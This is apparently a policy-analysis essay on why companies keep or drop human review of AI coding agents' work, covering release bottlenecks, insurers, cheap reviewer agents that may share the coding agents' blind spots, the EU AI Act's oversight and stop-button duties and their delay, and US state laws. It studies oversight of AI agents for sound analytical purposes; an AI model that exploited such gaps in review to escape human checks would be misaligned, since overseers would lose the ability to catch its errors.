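Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links in software production. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At any value below 1, even unlimited free code would increase releases by only a limited amount, because people still have to do the later work.

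The study doesn't show that human review is the main bottleneck in releasing software. Interactive coding agents raised commits by 109% but new pull requests by only 65%, and reviewers can't have caused that gap because it arises before they see a pull request. People also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for release, and any of these steps could limit releases too. Managers could still read the results as a reason to remove review, because if it were the main bottleneck, speeding it up should produce more releases than writing code even faster would.

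Customers may not reward the extra releases either. Apple's store went from 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces studied. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. If the apps are poor, a check that improves quality could be worth more to a developer than another release.

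On balance, this weakens the commercial case for removing checks. It suggests that many companies would lose few customers by releasing more slowly, which puts them near the left-hand column of the table. But the check itself would still cost the same, so a company that bears 30% of the harm would still drop it. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses. A business customer who needs a particular feature may well switch to whichever supplier delivers it first.

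### What could keep checks in place

A company near the bottom of the table, as Amazon was, has a good reason to pay for checks. A company whose agents screen loan applications is closer to the top, because an applicant they wrongly reject may never find out why.

Customers can change the calculation by insisting on checks. If dropping the check would cost the company contracts worth $0.3 million in profit, even a company that bears 30% of the harm would lose $0.6 million and save only $0.5 million. This works only if customers can tell a real check from an empty one. A contract that requires a human to sign off on every change might only produce more approvals without comment, much as a hospital's double check leaves two signatures whether or not the nurses checked carefully.

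Insurers have more expertise and could charge a higher premium to companies that don't check their agents. But an insurer that demands expensive checks may lose business to one that doesn't, so the competitive pressure to skip checks can move from the company to its insurer. Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents found that in the depressed market of the 1980s, competition had made underwriters ineffective as a check on safety, and shipowners influenced the societies that classify ships.

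Cheap machine review probably does the most to preserve some kind of check. Suppose a reviewer agent costs $50,000 a year and prevents 60% of the harm in the example. A company that bears 30% of the harm avoids $180,000 in losses, so it keeps the reviewer agent without outside pressure.

With the same reviewer agent in place, however, only $0.4 million of harm is left to prevent, so a human check that costs $0.5 million is no longer worth having, even for society as a whole. Dropping the human check would be reasonable if the reviewer agent really prevented 60% of the harm. If it shares the coding agents' blind spots and prevents only 30%, the human check would still prevent $0.7 million of harm and be worth its cost. A company that never measures what its reviewer agent misses can't tell which case it is in. The company that He and colleagues studied moved from human to machine review, and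 Anthropic did the same when it changed Claude Code's default.

### Laws that bind every rival

A law can address both reasons for dropping the check in the example. It can require the check even when other people bear the harm. Because rivals must comply too, nobody loses customers by keeping the check, just as no US stock exchange loses trade to another during a market-wide halt.

The main law of this kind for AI is the European Union's AI Act. Its oversight rule, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state, which is the same condition that makes a sailor's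 veto harmless on an aircraft carrier.

The article requires a strict form of redundancy for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers allowed an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, both people may come from the same organization, and one of them may be the system's operator.

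None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, slow progress on the technical standards was a key factor in the delay. The Council also presents the change as part of a drive to simplify rules, which suggests that there is pressure to reduce friction required by law as well.

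Even once the rules apply, many agent organizations will fall outside them. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that an agent counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A team of agents that maintains a web shop's code probably meets neither condition. The Act also places heavier duties on the provider that builds a system than on the company that uses it. The provider must design the system for oversight and explain the necessary measures, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the company to put those measures in place. The company must assign competent people to oversee the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. A company whose twenty agents together take 600 actions an hour might therefore satisfy the law with one trained person who can stop them.

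New US state laws regulate agent organizations even less. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Both require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar Illinois law will add annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An audit might examine how a developer supervises its own agents, if the developer's framework covers them. But these requirements don't specify how many reviewers an ordinary company's agents need or which actions must wait for a person.

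More detailed rules would be slow to write. Rasmussen noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate ones, which helps explain why lawmakers turned to general duties. A general duty suits agents better because companies change their models and tools every few months. But it also lets each company decide how much checking is enough, which brings back the cost pressure the law was supposed to remove.

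### Which forecasts hold up

Human review of routine code will probably keep shrinking as machine review replaces it. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the shift has already happened at the company studied by He and colleagues and among users of Claude Code, and in both cases cost and effort favored it.

Companies are likely to keep human checks longest on the few systems where a failure is noticed quickly and costs the company itself a lot of money. The arithmetic supports this, but Amazon is only one case. Where the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear, companies will probably drop human checks unless customers or the law require them.

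The evidence doesn't support the stronger prediction that competition will remove all friction. Machine checks are becoming cheap enough to save companies more than they cost, and speed seems to win fewer customers than would be expected from the growth in code. But it is also too early to conclude that companies can safely do without human reviewers, because a steady rate of reverted changes is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

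The most important missing figure is the number of serious incidents per change, with and without human review. One company's records may not be enough to measure it. Suppose that one human-reviewed change in 10,000 causes a serious incident, and that dropping human review doubles the rate. If half of the 196,212 pull requests in the study by He and colleagues had human review and half did not, there would be about 10 incidents in the reviewed half and 20 in the other, a difference that could still be due to chance. Several companies would have to pool their records, including the incidents they would rather not publish.

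Better data on the other numbers in the example would help too. Companies know how many customers they lose after an outage, but they have a much harder time counting those who left because a feature came late. Lawsuits and refunds reflect only the harm that the company pays for. Insurers could supply some of the missing data by publishing which checks they require and whether companies with those checks make fewer claims.
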